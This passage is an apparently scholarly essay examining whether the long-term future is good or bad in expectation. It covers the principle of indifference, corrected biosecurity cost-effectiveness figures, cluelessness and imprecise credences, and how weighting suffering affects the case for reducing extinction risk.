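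Kruus fills this gap with the principle of indifference, which gives two possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to think either more likely. The principle can produce contradictions when quantities vary continuously. Suppose we know only that a square's sides are at most 2 metres long. Treating every length as equally likely gives a 50% chance that the sides are under 1 metre, but treating every area as equally likely gives a 25% chance.

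He answers that the future is a special case because every possible future has an exact, equally plausible counterpart, with a dystopia for each utopia. This pairing would fix the odds and so avoid the problem with the square. It would also make the expected value zero, which even odds alone would not do if good futures were larger than bad ones.

But optimists and pessimists deny that the counterparts are equally plausible. Optimists point to the rarity of deliberate cruelty, and pessimists to the many things that must go right in an excellent future. Kruus has to hold that these arguments carry no weight over such long periods, or that they exactly cancel. His warning that principles of human behaviour might stop applying is a good reason to trust the arguments less, but even an argument that is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong is enough to make one kind of future more likely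 than the other.

Kruus's reply to another objection shows how hard it is to keep the two probabilities equal. The objection is that human lives are seldom so bad that it would have been better never to be born, perhaps because of something in our biology, and that this might make a good future more likely. Kruus responds that wild animals probably experience more suffering than enjoyment, that natural selection can favour bad feelings, and that people may underestimate the risk of astronomical suffering. But these are reasons for pessimism rather than ignorance, and if they carry weight, they could move the probability of a good future below one half. Kruus considers the question unsettled.

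### How far above one half the odds must be

If people are not completely ignorant, the valuation depends on *p*, the probability that the long-term future is good on balance. Kruus imagines a range of futures, from one in which every life is good to one in which every life is bad. In one version of his model, all the good futures are equally likely, and so are all the bad ones. If each life counts as +1 or −1 and there are *N* lives, the good futures average *N*/2 and the bad ones average −*N*/2. The expected value is then

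*p* × *N*/2 − (1 − *p*) × *N*/2 = (2*p* − 1) × *N*/2.

He calls the future astronomically valuable if this comes to at least 10^14 good lives, the smallest figure that Greaves and MacAskill use. That requires

*p* = 1/2 + 10^14/*N*.

With 10^18 future lives, *p* has to be 50.01%, but with 10^24 it has to be only 50.00000001%. So if the future is very large, *p* has to be only slightly above 50% for the future to count as astronomically valuable.

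For a small future of 10^14 lives, Kruus gives a threshold of 100%, but the formula gives an impossible 150%, because good futures average only half the maximum. The future may be far smaller than that if birth rates stay low. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. In that case, no value of *p* could make the future worth 10^14 lives.

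### The biosecurity test, recalculated

Kruus also applies his argument to a cost estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, consider the same $250 billion of healthcare spending as Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic example. It would keep the world's health systems up to international standards for a century, and they too assume that it would remove 1% of the extinction risk. They chose a low figure because anyone who wanted to cause extinction would probably design a pathogen to defeat medical treatment. Their formula is

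cost per life-year = *C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*),

where *C* is the cost, *N* is now the expected number of such catastrophes in a century, *L* is the life-years lost in each, about 10^16, and *R* is the share of the risk removed, 0.01. They estimate *N* from an informal survey, from assessments of laboratory research on dangerous pathogens, and from the death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks.

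Under symmetric ignorance, only the people alive now count, so *L* falls by a factor of 25,000, to 4×10^11, and every cost should rise by the same factor. The lowest original estimate, 12.5 cents per life-year, should become $3,125, but Kruus gives $31.57. All six of his costs match the formula if *R* is 0.99, the share of the risk that remains, and none match if it is 0.01, the share removed. The mistake may have begun with his description of the spending, which, like Thorstad's, has it bringing *N* down to 0.99*N*.

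Both also give the survey's lower figure as 0.005, but the survey put the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic at 0.05%, which is 0.0005. Only 0.0005 produces the original cost of $5.

The last two columns of the table come from rerunning the formula with *R* at 0.01 and the lower survey figure at 0.0005, and they appear in none of these papers. The final column gives the probability of a good future at which the spending would be as cost-effective as a charity that saves a life-year for $100. Thorstad derives that benchmark from figures by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

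| Source of *N* | *N* | Original cost | Kruus's cost under symmetric ignorance | Corrected cost | *p* needed to match $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, high | 0.02 | $0.125 | $31.57 | $3,125 | 50.1% |
| Survey, low | 0.0005 | $5 | $126 | $125,000 | 55% |
| Wars and terrorism, high | 1.4×10^-4 | $18 | $4,509 | $446,000 | 68% |
| Laboratory research, high | 8×10^-5 | $31 | $7,891 | $781,000 | 81% |
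| Wars and terrorism, low | 5×10^-5 | $50 | $12,626 | $1.25 million | about 100% |
| Laboratory research, low | 1.6×10^-6 | $1,600 | $394,571 | $39 million | impossible |

Correcting *R* makes the costs 99 times higher than Kruus's, and correcting the lower survey figure raises that row another tenfold. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own figures are a rough check. When they discount future costs and benefits at 5% a year, which gives later generations little weight, the survey estimates give $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year. The corrected costs are about 2.4 times as high as these, while Kruus's cheapest figure is about 40 times too low.

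The correction strengthens his conclusion about complete ignorance. He found that biosecurity spending beat the charity on one estimate out of six, but with the correction it doesn't beat the charity on any of them. Including everyone who will live in the coming century wouldn't change that. Ten billion people over 100 years makes 10^12 life-years, which would lower the costs by a factor of 2.5, to $1,250 at best.

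Kruus's conclusion about partial ignorance does not hold up. With *R* corrected, *p* has to be about 81% for biosecurity to match the charity on four of the six estimates. Kruus reports that it needs to be only 50.1% (the costs he prints correspond to about 50.3%), and so considers the case for biosecurity quite robust. The 81% comes from the fourth-highest estimate of risk, on which the spending must protect a future worth 3.125×10^15 good life-years, and (2*p* − 1) × 10^16/2 reaches that level when *p* is 0.8125. For someone who thought the future 60% likely to be good, biosecurity would match the charity on only two estimates.

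These results depend on how small the biological risk is, and the case for AI safety spending could be much stronger. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures (a 0.1% risk, of which $1 billion averts 1%), saving a life-year would cost $250 under symmetric ignorance if the catastrophe killed everyone. If the risk were 10% and the same money still averted 1% of it, the cost would be $2.50, far less than the charity's. How much risk the money would avert is a guess, but symmetric ignorance doesn't make every effort to prevent extinction a poor use of money.

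### Just above and just below one half

Kruus asks only how far *p* has to rise above one half, but *p* could also fall below it. The next table uses his model of evenly spread futures to value a 0.1-percentage-point cut in extinction risk, including the benefit to people alive now. The smallest future contains 30 billion lives of 100 years each, and the largest contains 10^24 such lives.

| *p* | 3×10^12 future life-years | 10^16 future life-years | 10^26 future life-years |
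|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | +4.3×10^8 | +10^11 | +10^21 |
| 50% | +4×10^8 | +4×10^8 | +4×10^8 |
| 49% | +3.7×10^8 | −10^11 | −10^21 |

In the smallest future, moving *p* one percentage point from 50% hardly matters, and saving humanity is worthwhile as long as *p* is above about 37%. With 10^16 life-years, the break-even point is 49.996%. Reducing the risk is then about 250 times as valuable at 51% as at 50%, and at 49% it is about as harmful as it is valuable at 51%. In the largest future, the break-even point is so close to 50% that the benefit to people alive now makes practically no difference.

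The break-even point is near one half only because the model makes bad futures as bad, on average, as good ones are good. If bad futures were half as bad, it would be near one third, and if they were twice as bad, near two thirds. Nobody can estimate either the probability or these averages to within a fraction of a percentage point. If the future is vast, putting the odds at "about fifty-fifty" therefore leaves open whether survival is hugely valuable or hugely harmful. Some philosophers think that when we are this ignorant, we should use a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

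## The view that the sign has no definite probability

Some philosophers think nobody has grounds to assign an exact probability to the long-term future being good. Even 50% is exact, since choosing it means rejecting 49% and 51%. On their view, people can't tell how strong the arguments for a good future are compared with those for a bad one, and their beliefs should leave that open rather than treat the arguments as balanced.

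### Two kinds of cluelessness

Suppose someone stops to help an old woman across a road. This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys, which delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of seconds is enough to change which child is conceived, and everything that child and its descendants do is then a consequence of the decision to stop. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, argues that such effects do not fade with time or cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the expected size of the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of effects, reaching about 80 after 10,000 of them.

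She calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it does no harm. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. The unforeseeable effects therefore add nothing to the expected value of either choice, and the person can decide based on the effects they foresee.

Complex cluelessness arises when there is some reason to think one option's long-run effects would tend to be much better, some reason of a different kind to think the other's would, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves's example is charities that distribute mosquito nets. Saving children's lives probably changes the size of the population, and reasonable people disagree about whether the world has too many people or too few. The arguments on each side draw on different evidence, so we can't assume by symmetry that they are equally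 strong. Greaves sees no plausible principle that requires equal credence in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

Uncertainty about whether the future will be good or bad seems to be a case of complex cluelessness. The optimistic argument depends on what powerful agents will want, and much of the pessimistic one depends on whether minds built for work will suffer, so the two arguments aren't symmetrical. *Axiological Cluelessness* matches utopias with dystopias, which in effect treats the question as a case of simple cluelessness.

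### A range instead of a number

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone with precise credences has a single probability function, which gives one number to each possibility. Someone with imprecise credences has a set of probability functions, none of which the evidence rules out. Each function reflects one way of weighing that evidence.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, illustrates the difference with Daniel Ellsberg's urn example. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing red is one third, but the probability of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability of black fits both choices, because the first requires it to be less than one third and the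 second requires it to be more.

*Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay in defence of imprecise credences, describes holding a range of this kind as suspending judgement. A person who does so answers "none of the above" when asked whether a good future is more likely than a bad one, less likely or equally likely. The range isn't a margin of error around a number that more thought would reveal.

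In the running example, the long-term future contains 10^16 life-years. Suppose that they will either all be good, at +1 each, or all be bad, at −1 each, and let *p* be the probability that they are good. A cut in extinction risk of 0.1 percentage points is then worth

0.001 × (2*p* − 1) × 10^16 = (2*p* − 1) × 10^13 life-years,

plus 4×10^8 for people alive now. If *p* may be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, the cut is worth between −2×10^12 and +4×10^12 life-years. The benefit to present people moves these figures by at most 0.02%.

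### What the decision rules recommend

Calculating expected value requires a single probability function, so anyone with a range of probabilities needs another decision rule. In a simple example, a government can pay for the cut in extinction risk, spend the same money on a health programme that saves 10^9 life-years among people alive now, or do nothing. For the moment, the example assumes that the health programme has no long-run effects.

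| Option | Value if *p* is 0.4 | Value if *p* is 0.7 | Maximality | Worst-case rule | Half worst, half best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the risk | −2×10^12 | +4×10^12 | Allowed | Rejected | Chosen |
| Health programme | +10^9 | +10^9 | Allowed | Chosen | Rejected |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | Ruled out | Rejected | Rejected |

Maximality rules out an option only if some other option is better on every probability function in the set. The health programme is always better than doing nothing, so doing nothing is ruled out. The programme is better than cutting the risk when *p* is 0.4 and worse when *p* is 0.7, so the government may choose either of those two.

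The worst-case rule picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest, which here is the health programme. Mogensen objects that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it. If the government applies the rule to the expected value of the whole future, and not just to the change each option makes, the worst case is always a future with *p* at 0.4, and anything that makes survival less likely improves that case. The awkward implication is that the rule would prefer raising the risk of extinction to doing nothing, even though most of the range for *p* is above one half.

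A third rule, which economists associate with Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases. With equal weights, cutting the risk scores +10^12 and wins easily. It keeps winning as long as the worst case gets less than about two thirds of the weight. But in this example, every choice of weights gives the same answer as some precise *p*, and equal weights give the same answer as a *p* of 0.55. Someone who thought any value of *p* was arbitrary should therefore think the same of the weights.

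Other rules treat compromises differently from maximality. Suppose the government splits its money between cutting the risk and the health programme, and loses a little to extra administration. Splitting is not the best option for any value of *p*. Mogensen also considers a rule that allows an option only if it is best on at least one function, and this rule forbids splitting. Maximality allows it, because splitting beats the health programme when *p* is high and beats cutting the risk when *p* is low.

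Greaves discusses a much stricter rule that permits an option only if no other option does better on any function. Here that would forbid all three and leave the government in a moral dilemma. She thinks the best account of how cluelessness feels is that there is no fact about which options are permitted. A choice between two options known to be equally good doesn't trouble anyone, but people facing complex cluelessness feel that one option may be much better and that they can't find out which.

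### Why a range differs from even odds

If *p* is exactly 0.5, only the 4×10^8 life-years of present people count in favour of cutting the risk, so cutting it is better than doing nothing but worse than the health programme. Any near-term benefit can decide between options that are otherwise equal.

When the probabilities range from 0.4 to 0.7, small near-term benefits don't settle the choice under maximality. Cutting the risk would beat doing nothing on every probability function only if its near-term benefits exceeded 2×10^12 life-years, which is five times the total remaining life of everyone alive, assuming 50 years each.

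Slight evidence makes as little difference as small benefits. *Should you go with your best guess?* gives an example about whether pausing AI development would lower extinction risk, a separate question from the sign of the future. Suppose a person who has no idea whether it would learns that an open letter calling for a pause has 40,000 signatures rather than 34,000. If their credence had been exactly 50%, even this slight evidence should tip them in favour, but if it had been a wide range, the whole range would move up a little and still include 50%.

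### Charities and extinction risk

Mogensen applies maximality to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on each experience it arranges for a seriously ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation saves the life of a child under five for about $4,500 by distributing mosquito nets. The nets look far better, but they may also affect population, economic growth, the environment and the pace of invention, and through these the risk of human extinction. He concludes that someone who cares only about the total good, has suitably imprecise credences and follows maximality need not prefer either charity.

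In the running example, even very small indirect effects can matter. If the health programme lowered extinction risk by more than one in two million, it would do net harm with *p* at 0.4. If it raised the risk by more than one in four million, it would do net harm with *p* at 0.7. In either case, maximality would no longer rule out doing nothing. People therefore can't avoid the problem by switching from work on extinction to ordinary charity.

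Mogensen says less about extinction risk itself. He doubts that impartial altruists who follow maximality would have to support work to reduce it, because nobody has good evidence that such work succeeds. Its effects take too long to observe, so people rely on the kind of conjecture that has done badly when it could be checked. This doubt is about whether the work succeeds, and doesn't depend on the future being bad. Doubt about the sign of the future's value would add to it, since even a measure certain to lower the risk would have a value somewhere between hugely negative and hugely positive.

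He admits he can't prove that a rational person's credences must be so spread out, and relies on what he considers a widely shared intuition. He argues only that nobody can rule out maximality. He is inclined to believe the usual effective altruist conclusions, but knows of no decision theory that supports them while giving due weight to the long term and to how little we know.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

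Some of the uncertainty comes from considerations that nobody has raised yet. According to *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025), precise probabilities look especially arbitrary when we know that we are unaware of relevant possibilities. To give a precise credence that the future is good, we would have to put a number on how likely it is that we are missing something important, and another on how likely it is that the missing consideration would favour a good future over a bad one.

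Suppose the known arguments, taken alone, make a good future exactly 60% likely. Someone thinks there is a 30% chance that an overlooked consideration would change this probability, and can say only that *p* would then be between 0.2 and 0.8. Their overall *p* ranges from 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48 to 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66. This range includes one half, even though their probability based on the known arguments was precise.

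Unawareness seldom matters in daily life. Nobody can list every way a sandwich might kill them, but people know roughly how food and digestion work, and they have eaten many sandwiches safely. They have no similar understanding or experience of a civilisation of digital minds. In their defence of strong longtermism, Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages trying to improve the far future, who would probably have overlooked the value of science and might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by violence. People today could be making an equally large mistake.

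With so much at stake, a hunch about whether the future will be good would be useful even if it were right only slightly more often than chance. It is reasonable to hope for that much accuracy if hunches are merely noisy, but they may also be biased in a direction nobody can identify. One reply is that the considerations people know about are a sample of all there are, so the unknown ones should tend to point the same way. This would work if the sample were random, but people tend to notice first what affects beings like themselves, which is one reason estimates of the future's value so often leave out animals.

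Trammell's *Simplifying cluelessness* (2019) shows that the worry doesn't depend on sets of probabilities. In his model, a person's guesses are no better than random until they have thought about a question for long enough, which might take thousandths of a second or thousands of years.

### A best guess that could easily change

Gregory Lewis, who also made the person-affecting cost estimate, thinks the time needed is usually short. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* he describes a forecasting question from December 2017 about whether any country besides the United Kingdom would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. He knew almost nothing about the politics of the other 27 members and guessed 10%. No country did, so he scored 0.02 on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 0.5. He averaged about 0.23 across many questions, compared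 with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. Someone whose range of probabilities for the referendum included 50% couldn't have said that betting against it at even odds was better than not betting.

This is good evidence that people who feel lost can still do better than chance. It is weaker evidence about the distant future, because the questions Lewis answered were settled within about a year and many had a usable base rate. He replies that forecasters often have to extend a base rate to an unusual case, and that judging the far future differs only in degree. *Should you go with your best guess?* answers that success in geopolitics does not settle how precise credences about unfamiliar subjects should be. The gap between the nuclear and border forecasts suggests that even a difference in degree could matter a lot.

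Lewis accepts that something is wrong with writing down a number and acting on it. He thinks the problem is that the number is fragile, meaning that further thought would probably change it. In simple cluelessness, the best guess is resilient because no amount of study will reveal which footstep prevents a hurricane. Study can help in complex cluelessness, and the mistake is to act before studying enough.

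The running example illustrates how much further research might be worth. Suppose a person's best guess for *p* is 0.55, and they expect a research project to move it to either 0.7 or 0.4, with equal probability. Cutting the risk now is worth 10^12 life-years in expectation. If they wait for the research and act only on the favourable result, the expected value is half of 4×10^12, or 2×10^12. Waiting is therefore better if the chance that they will still be able to cut the risk is more than 50%. Being able to make this calculation is a clear advantage of precise credences, since it can't be done with only a range for *p*. But it requires a probability for each result of the research, and a sceptic about *p* will doubt those probabilities as well.

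### Whether ranges are any less arbitrary

One objection is that the two ends of a range such as 0.4–0.7 are as arbitrary as a single probability such as 0.55. *Should you go with your best guess?* concedes that the ends of any range are vague and that a formal model has to put them somewhere, but holds that a range is still less arbitrary than a point. The objection succeeds against anyone whose range ends close to one half, but is weak against a range that extends well past one half on both sides. Changing the range from 0.4–0.7 to 0.35–0.75 leaves maximality's advice the same, whereas changing it to 0.51–0.7 makes cutting the risk compulsory, because cutting it now beats both alternatives on every function.

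Lewis makes the related point that a single probability function can block a comparison. If 99 functions put *p* at 0.6 and one puts it at 0.45, maximality doesn't require the government to cut the risk, although the average is nearly 0.6. He thinks people nearly always have some sense of which functions are more plausible and should use it. Kollin and colleagues reply that it borders on incoherence to call precise probabilities arbitrary and then demand precise weights for them. That is a fair answer to the demand for exact weights. It is less convincing when one function is plainly far-fetched, but then the person could leave that function out.

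He also warns that wide ranges hardly respond to evidence. Someone who allows a coin any bias will still allow any bias after a thousand flips, because for each possible bias, some starting function leads to it. The range of 0.4 to 0.7 responds much more. Evidence 1.5 times as likely if the future is good would raise the lower end to 0.5 and the upper end to about 0.78, and slightly stronger evidence would settle the choice between cutting the risk and doing nothing. With a range of 0.01 to 0.99, raising the lower end to 0.5 would take evidence 99 times as likely if the future is good. Both calculations assume that the evidence is equally strong under every function in the range, which may not be true of evidence about the distant future.

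The philosopher Richard Chappell argues more broadly that arguments for cluelessness rely on principles that would rule out almost every contestable belief, including all of philosophy. He says we can reasonably expect that whoever invented the paperclip increased the number of paperclips that will ever exist. His point succeeds against anyone who thinks inconclusive evidence never justifies leaning one way, but it doesn't show that the evidence about whether the future will be good is as strong as the evidence about paperclips. Greaves has a similar doubt about her own account. Choosing a job or deciding whether to have children also involves strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people aren't paralysed. She suggests that either altruists should worry less or complex cluelessness isn't the real source of their discomfort.

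### Several choices in a row

Maximality can also let people pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose a government can adopt a safety measure that lowers extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points, and then a research programme that raises it by the same amount. Each also saves 10^9 life-years among people alive now. If the government adopts both, the effects on extinction cancel and the policies are certain to save 2×10^9 life-years. But each policy on its own is good on some probability functions and bad on others, so maximality allows the government to refuse the first and then the second. Mogensen discusses a version with two bets that comes from the philosopher Adam Elga.

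The usual defence is to judge whole plans. Refusing both policies is worse than adopting both on every function, so a government that knows both choices are coming must not plan to refuse both. This answers the objection when the whole sequence is known in advance. It doesn't help a government that refuses the first policy before hearing of the second, but that government never had the chance to knowingly choose the certain gain.

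### Choosing without a best guess

People still have to act, and Lewis says that if he were forced to choose between the two charities, he wouldn't flip a coin. If someone always favors the same option when forced to choose, perhaps that preference reveals their real credence. *Should you go with your best guess?* answers that a forced choice needn't reveal a belief about total consequences, because other reasons can settle it, such as a duty not to harm people or to end an ongoing atrocity. The objection does show that maximality is incomplete as a guide to action, but not that a probability is needed to complete it.

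Kollin and colleagues propose a rule called bracketing to fill the gap, and test it on a simplified version of the choice between the charities. Buying nets gives one child 10 units of value, and granting a wish gives another child 1. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 0.3 if the donor grants the wish, and anything from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor buys nets. The wish then has an expected value of 6, and the nets have an expected value between −60 and 15, so maximality allows either. Bracketing sets aside future generations, because the donor can't say which option is better for them, and chooses the nets because they are better for the two children together, by 10 units to 1.

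One version of the rule ignores every person about whom the decision maker is clueless. This can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a policy gives Ann +10 and Bob −9 if some event happens, and Ann −10 and Bob +11 if it doesn't, while Carl loses 0.5 either way. If the probability of the event could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, the decision maker is clueless about Ann and about Bob, so only Carl counts and the policy looks bad, even though the total is +0.5 whether or not the event happens. Kollin and colleagues prefer a version that uses the largest groups about which the decision maker isn't clueless. This version treats Ann, Bob and Carl as one group and approves the policy.

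Both versions can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Critics object that someone could lead a person with such rankings through a series of trades that leaves them worse off with nothing in return. Kollin and colleagues respond with an extended version for sequences of choices that avoids this result.

They argue that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits over work aimed at the long term. In the running example, if the government treats the whole long-term future as one beneficiary and sets it aside, it compares only the benefits to people alive now. Cutting the risk then beats doing nothing by 4×10^8 life-years, and the health programme beats cutting the risk. Even odds give the same ranking, but bracketing doesn't require believing that good and bad futures are equally likely.

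The ranking depends on how the government divides up the beneficiaries. Suppose it divides the future into smaller pieces and groups just under 2×10^12 future life-years with the people the health programme doesn't reach. For this group, cutting the risk is worth between slightly more than zero and about 1.2×10^9 life-years, so it is better than the health programme on every function. If the group also included the people the programme helps, or more of the future, the two options could no longer be compared. This is therefore one of the largest groups for which they can be compared. Cutting the risk is better for this group, but the health programme is better for the group of everyone alive now, so bracketing doesn't rank the two options.

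## How the result depends on the weight given to suffering

Someone who knew exactly how much happiness and suffering the long-term future will contain could still be unsure of its sign. In the worked example, *m* combined a forecast with a judgement about how much happiness balances a given amount of suffering. To separate the two, let *G* be the expected amount of happiness, *B* the expected amount of suffering, and *w* the suffering weight, meaning the number of units of happiness needed to balance one unit of suffering. Then

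net value = *G* − *wB*,

which is zero when *w* = *G*/*B*. The table sets *B* at 1.

| *G*/*B* | *w* = 1 | *w* = 4 | *w* = 10 | *w* = 100 | Sign flips at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | −2 | −8 | −98 | *w* = 2 |
| 10 | +9 | +6 | 0 | −90 | *w* = 10 |
| 1,000 | +999 | +996 | +990 | +900 | *w* = 1,000 |

At MacAskill's weight of roughly 4 to 10, a future with twice as much happiness as suffering is bad. But even at a weight of 100, a future with a thousand times as much happiness as suffering is clearly good, so judging whether the future will be good also requires a forecast of how much of each it will contain.

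In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus also compares the ratio of good to bad that someone expects in the future with their moral exchange rate between the two. The further the expected ratio exceeds the exchange rate, the stronger their case for preventing extinction. If the exchange rate is higher, they have more reason to prevent s-risks or to improve the future without making its existence more likely.

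### What the weight measures

Althaus shares Knutsson's doubts about units of happiness and suffering, so he thinks a weight means little until someone specifies which happiness and suffering they are comparing. He suggests asking people how large *X* would have to be for them to create a new world in which 100 people suffer extremely and *X* people live in a utopia. Someone who answers 10,000 needs 100 utopian lives to make up for each life of extreme suffering.

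But a person may give different weights to different kinds of suffering. Althaus imagines Anna, who gives torture an enormous weight and depression a tiny one. She would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for one good hour.

The exchange rate, like the probability of a good future, may be imprecise. If someone can say only that *w* lies between 4 and 20, a future with a *G*/*B* of 10 is worth anything from +6 to −10, and they can't tell whether its value is positive or negative even with a perfect forecast.

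### From equal weights to suffering that nothing outweighs

Classical utilitarians set *w* at 1. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, knows of nobody who treats promoting happiness as fundamentally more important than relieving suffering, so the dispute is about how far, if at all, *w* should exceed 1.

Suffering-focused views either give suffering extra weight or hold that some suffering cannot be outweighed by anything. A large finite weight changes the value of present lives as well as future ones. If an ordinary life today contains ten times as much happiness as suffering, a weight of 100 on suffering makes that life bad on balance. Anyone who finds this absurd but still wants a weight of 100 will probably have to apply it only to the worst suffering.

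Prioritarianism also gives extra weight to suffering, because it holds that a gain matters more the worse off the recipient is. One way to model this is to convert each life's welfare *x* into a moral value of 1 − e^(−*x*). A life at −1 then counts about 2.7 times as much as a life at +1, and a life at −3 about 20 times as much as a life at +3. Ten lives at +1 therefore outweigh one at −1, but ten at +3 don't outweigh one at −3. Because the weight grows with the depth of the misery, a forecast of average welfare isn't enough to determine whether the future is good overall.

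Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from the welfare of each life before adding up the results. If the critical level is 20 and future lives have a welfare of 15, each life is good for the person living it, but adding it makes the world worse by 5. Mogensen applies this to the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy run by minds copied from human brains. Many copies would exist for only minutes or hours to do one task, so their lifetime welfare would almost certainly fall below the critical level. Critical-level views would therefore count this future as a catastrophe, even though the total view might rate it highly.

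The views that give suffering the most weight hold that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. Someone with such a view compares options by how much extreme suffering they expect from each, and considers everything else only to break ties. The ratio *G*/*B* then doesn't matter, because any expected extreme suffering determines the sign. Knutsson goes further and denies that positive welfare exists, which removes *G* from the formula.

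The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* gives one reason for such views: suffering has a victim, whereas nobody is troubled by the absence of a happy person who never existed. On this view, creating happiness in one place can't cancel out misery in another.

### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

The main argument against equal weights starts from a well-known problem for the total view, which Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of excellent lives, the total view ranks some much larger population of lives barely worth living as better. In the Very Repugnant Conclusion, the larger population also includes a huge number of people who only suffer, and the total view still ranks it as better if it has enough lives barely worth living.

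Suppose one world has ten billion people with welfare of +100 and no suffering. Another has a hundred billion people at −100, plus 1.2×10^15 people at +0.01. Total welfare is 10^12 in the first world and 2×10^12 in the second, so the second is better on the total view, despite its hundred billion people in agony. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* reports that MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to the view he favours.

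A finite weight on suffering only changes how many good lives are needed to outweigh it. With *w* at 100, the world with the agony needs about 10^17 barely good lives to be the better one, and the theory allows that many. Replacing happiness with knowledge, beauty or justice doesn't avoid this result, as long as enough of it can outweigh any amount of suffering.

The Very Repugnant Conclusion conflicts with what suffering-focused writers call the Perfection Dominance Principle. According to this principle, a world where everyone's life is as good as you like and nobody experiences anything bad is no worse than a world where any number of beings experience only terrible suffering, whoever else lives there. The principle is hard to deny, and accepting it means rejecting every view on which enough small goods can outweigh any misery.

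Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, reaches a similar result with a different argument. He assumes that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living. He also assumes that enough of those slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones. If one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad lives, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than 10^16 slightly bad ones, which contradicts the first assumption. The same contradiction follows for any other number in place of a million, so one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. It therefore also outweighs any number of good lives, since enough slightly bad lives can do so.

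Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion, and there are ways to avoid it. One is to accept the total view, on which the assumption about torture is false and enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. Another is to hold that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones can outweigh them. The best human lives might then outweigh the lives of any number of farmed chickens, provided the chickens' lives are only slightly bad. Someone could also deny that every pair of populations is comparable, but this only weakens the conclusion, so that some fixed number of tortured lives, rather than a single one, outweighs any amount of good.

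### Scope neglect, thresholds and tiny probabilities

Critics suspect that the argument relies on scope neglect, the tendency to respond in much the same way to very different large numbers. People can picture torture more easily than 10^15 slightly good lives. This is a fair reason to distrust the intuition, though scope neglect equally affects how people respond to the vast number of people suffering.

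A harder problem is deciding which pains can never add up to torture. Suppose there is a series of pains from torture down to a pinprick, each slightly milder than the one before. If enough cases of each milder pain are worse than one case of the pain before it, then enough pinpricks are worse than torture. Avoiding this conclusion requires holding that, at some point in the series, a slightly milder pain can never add up to the one before, however many people feel it. Defenders of this view answer that similar reasoning fails elsewhere. A person who repeatedly accepts a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize ends up trading a good life for almost no chance of an astronomically good one. Most people refuse to go that far, so they already think that a series of small, reasonable steps can lead to an unreasonable result.

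Tiny probabilities are an even bigger problem for the view that nothing can outweigh torture. It implies that a mediocre world is better than a near-utopia with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a single tortured life. Almost any action slightly changes the probability of torture, so other considerations would almost never decide a choice. Defenders reply that the total view has the same problem, because a minute chance of 10^24 good lives can also outweigh everything else. That is a good reply to longtermists who rely on such calculations, but it doesn't make either result easier to accept.

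Mogensen thinks the view's greatest drawback is that it seems to support extinction. He suggests that it could set the threshold for torture at a level of welfare so low that nobody can be sure any life will ever reach it. This helps only if people may ignore small probabilities. In a future of 10^24 lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of torture per life still means a trillion tortured lives in expectation. He also points out that what people should do doesn't follow from a ranking of outcomes alone. Suffering-focused writers argue firmly against trying to make extinction more likely, partly because they think altruists should cooperate with people who have other values.

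### Why intuitions may also lean the other way

Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" describes a happy city whose prosperity depends on the misery of one child. Mogensen thinks readers who side with the people who leave are reacting to the wrong of using a child in this way, rather than expressing a belief that nothing can make up for the child's suffering. His own reaction fades when he imagines a child in a distant country whose misery does nothing for the city, but whose rescue would destroy the city. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld says his reaction to a similar case does not fade.

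Suffering-focused writers offer explanations of why people think happiness can outweigh suffering. Evolution would favour creatures that found life worth living whether or not it was, and cultures that discouraged having children would tend to die out. When people accept pain for some benefit, the benefit often prevents or relieves other suffering, so it is hard to tell how much they value it for its own sake. Contentment without highs can look boring from outside, even if nothing is missing for the person who feels it. And few people would say that, if humans had never existed, it would be wrong to leave things that way.

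These explanations make it harder to be confident in any particular weight, but they don't show that *w* is high, just as scope neglect doesn't show that it is low.

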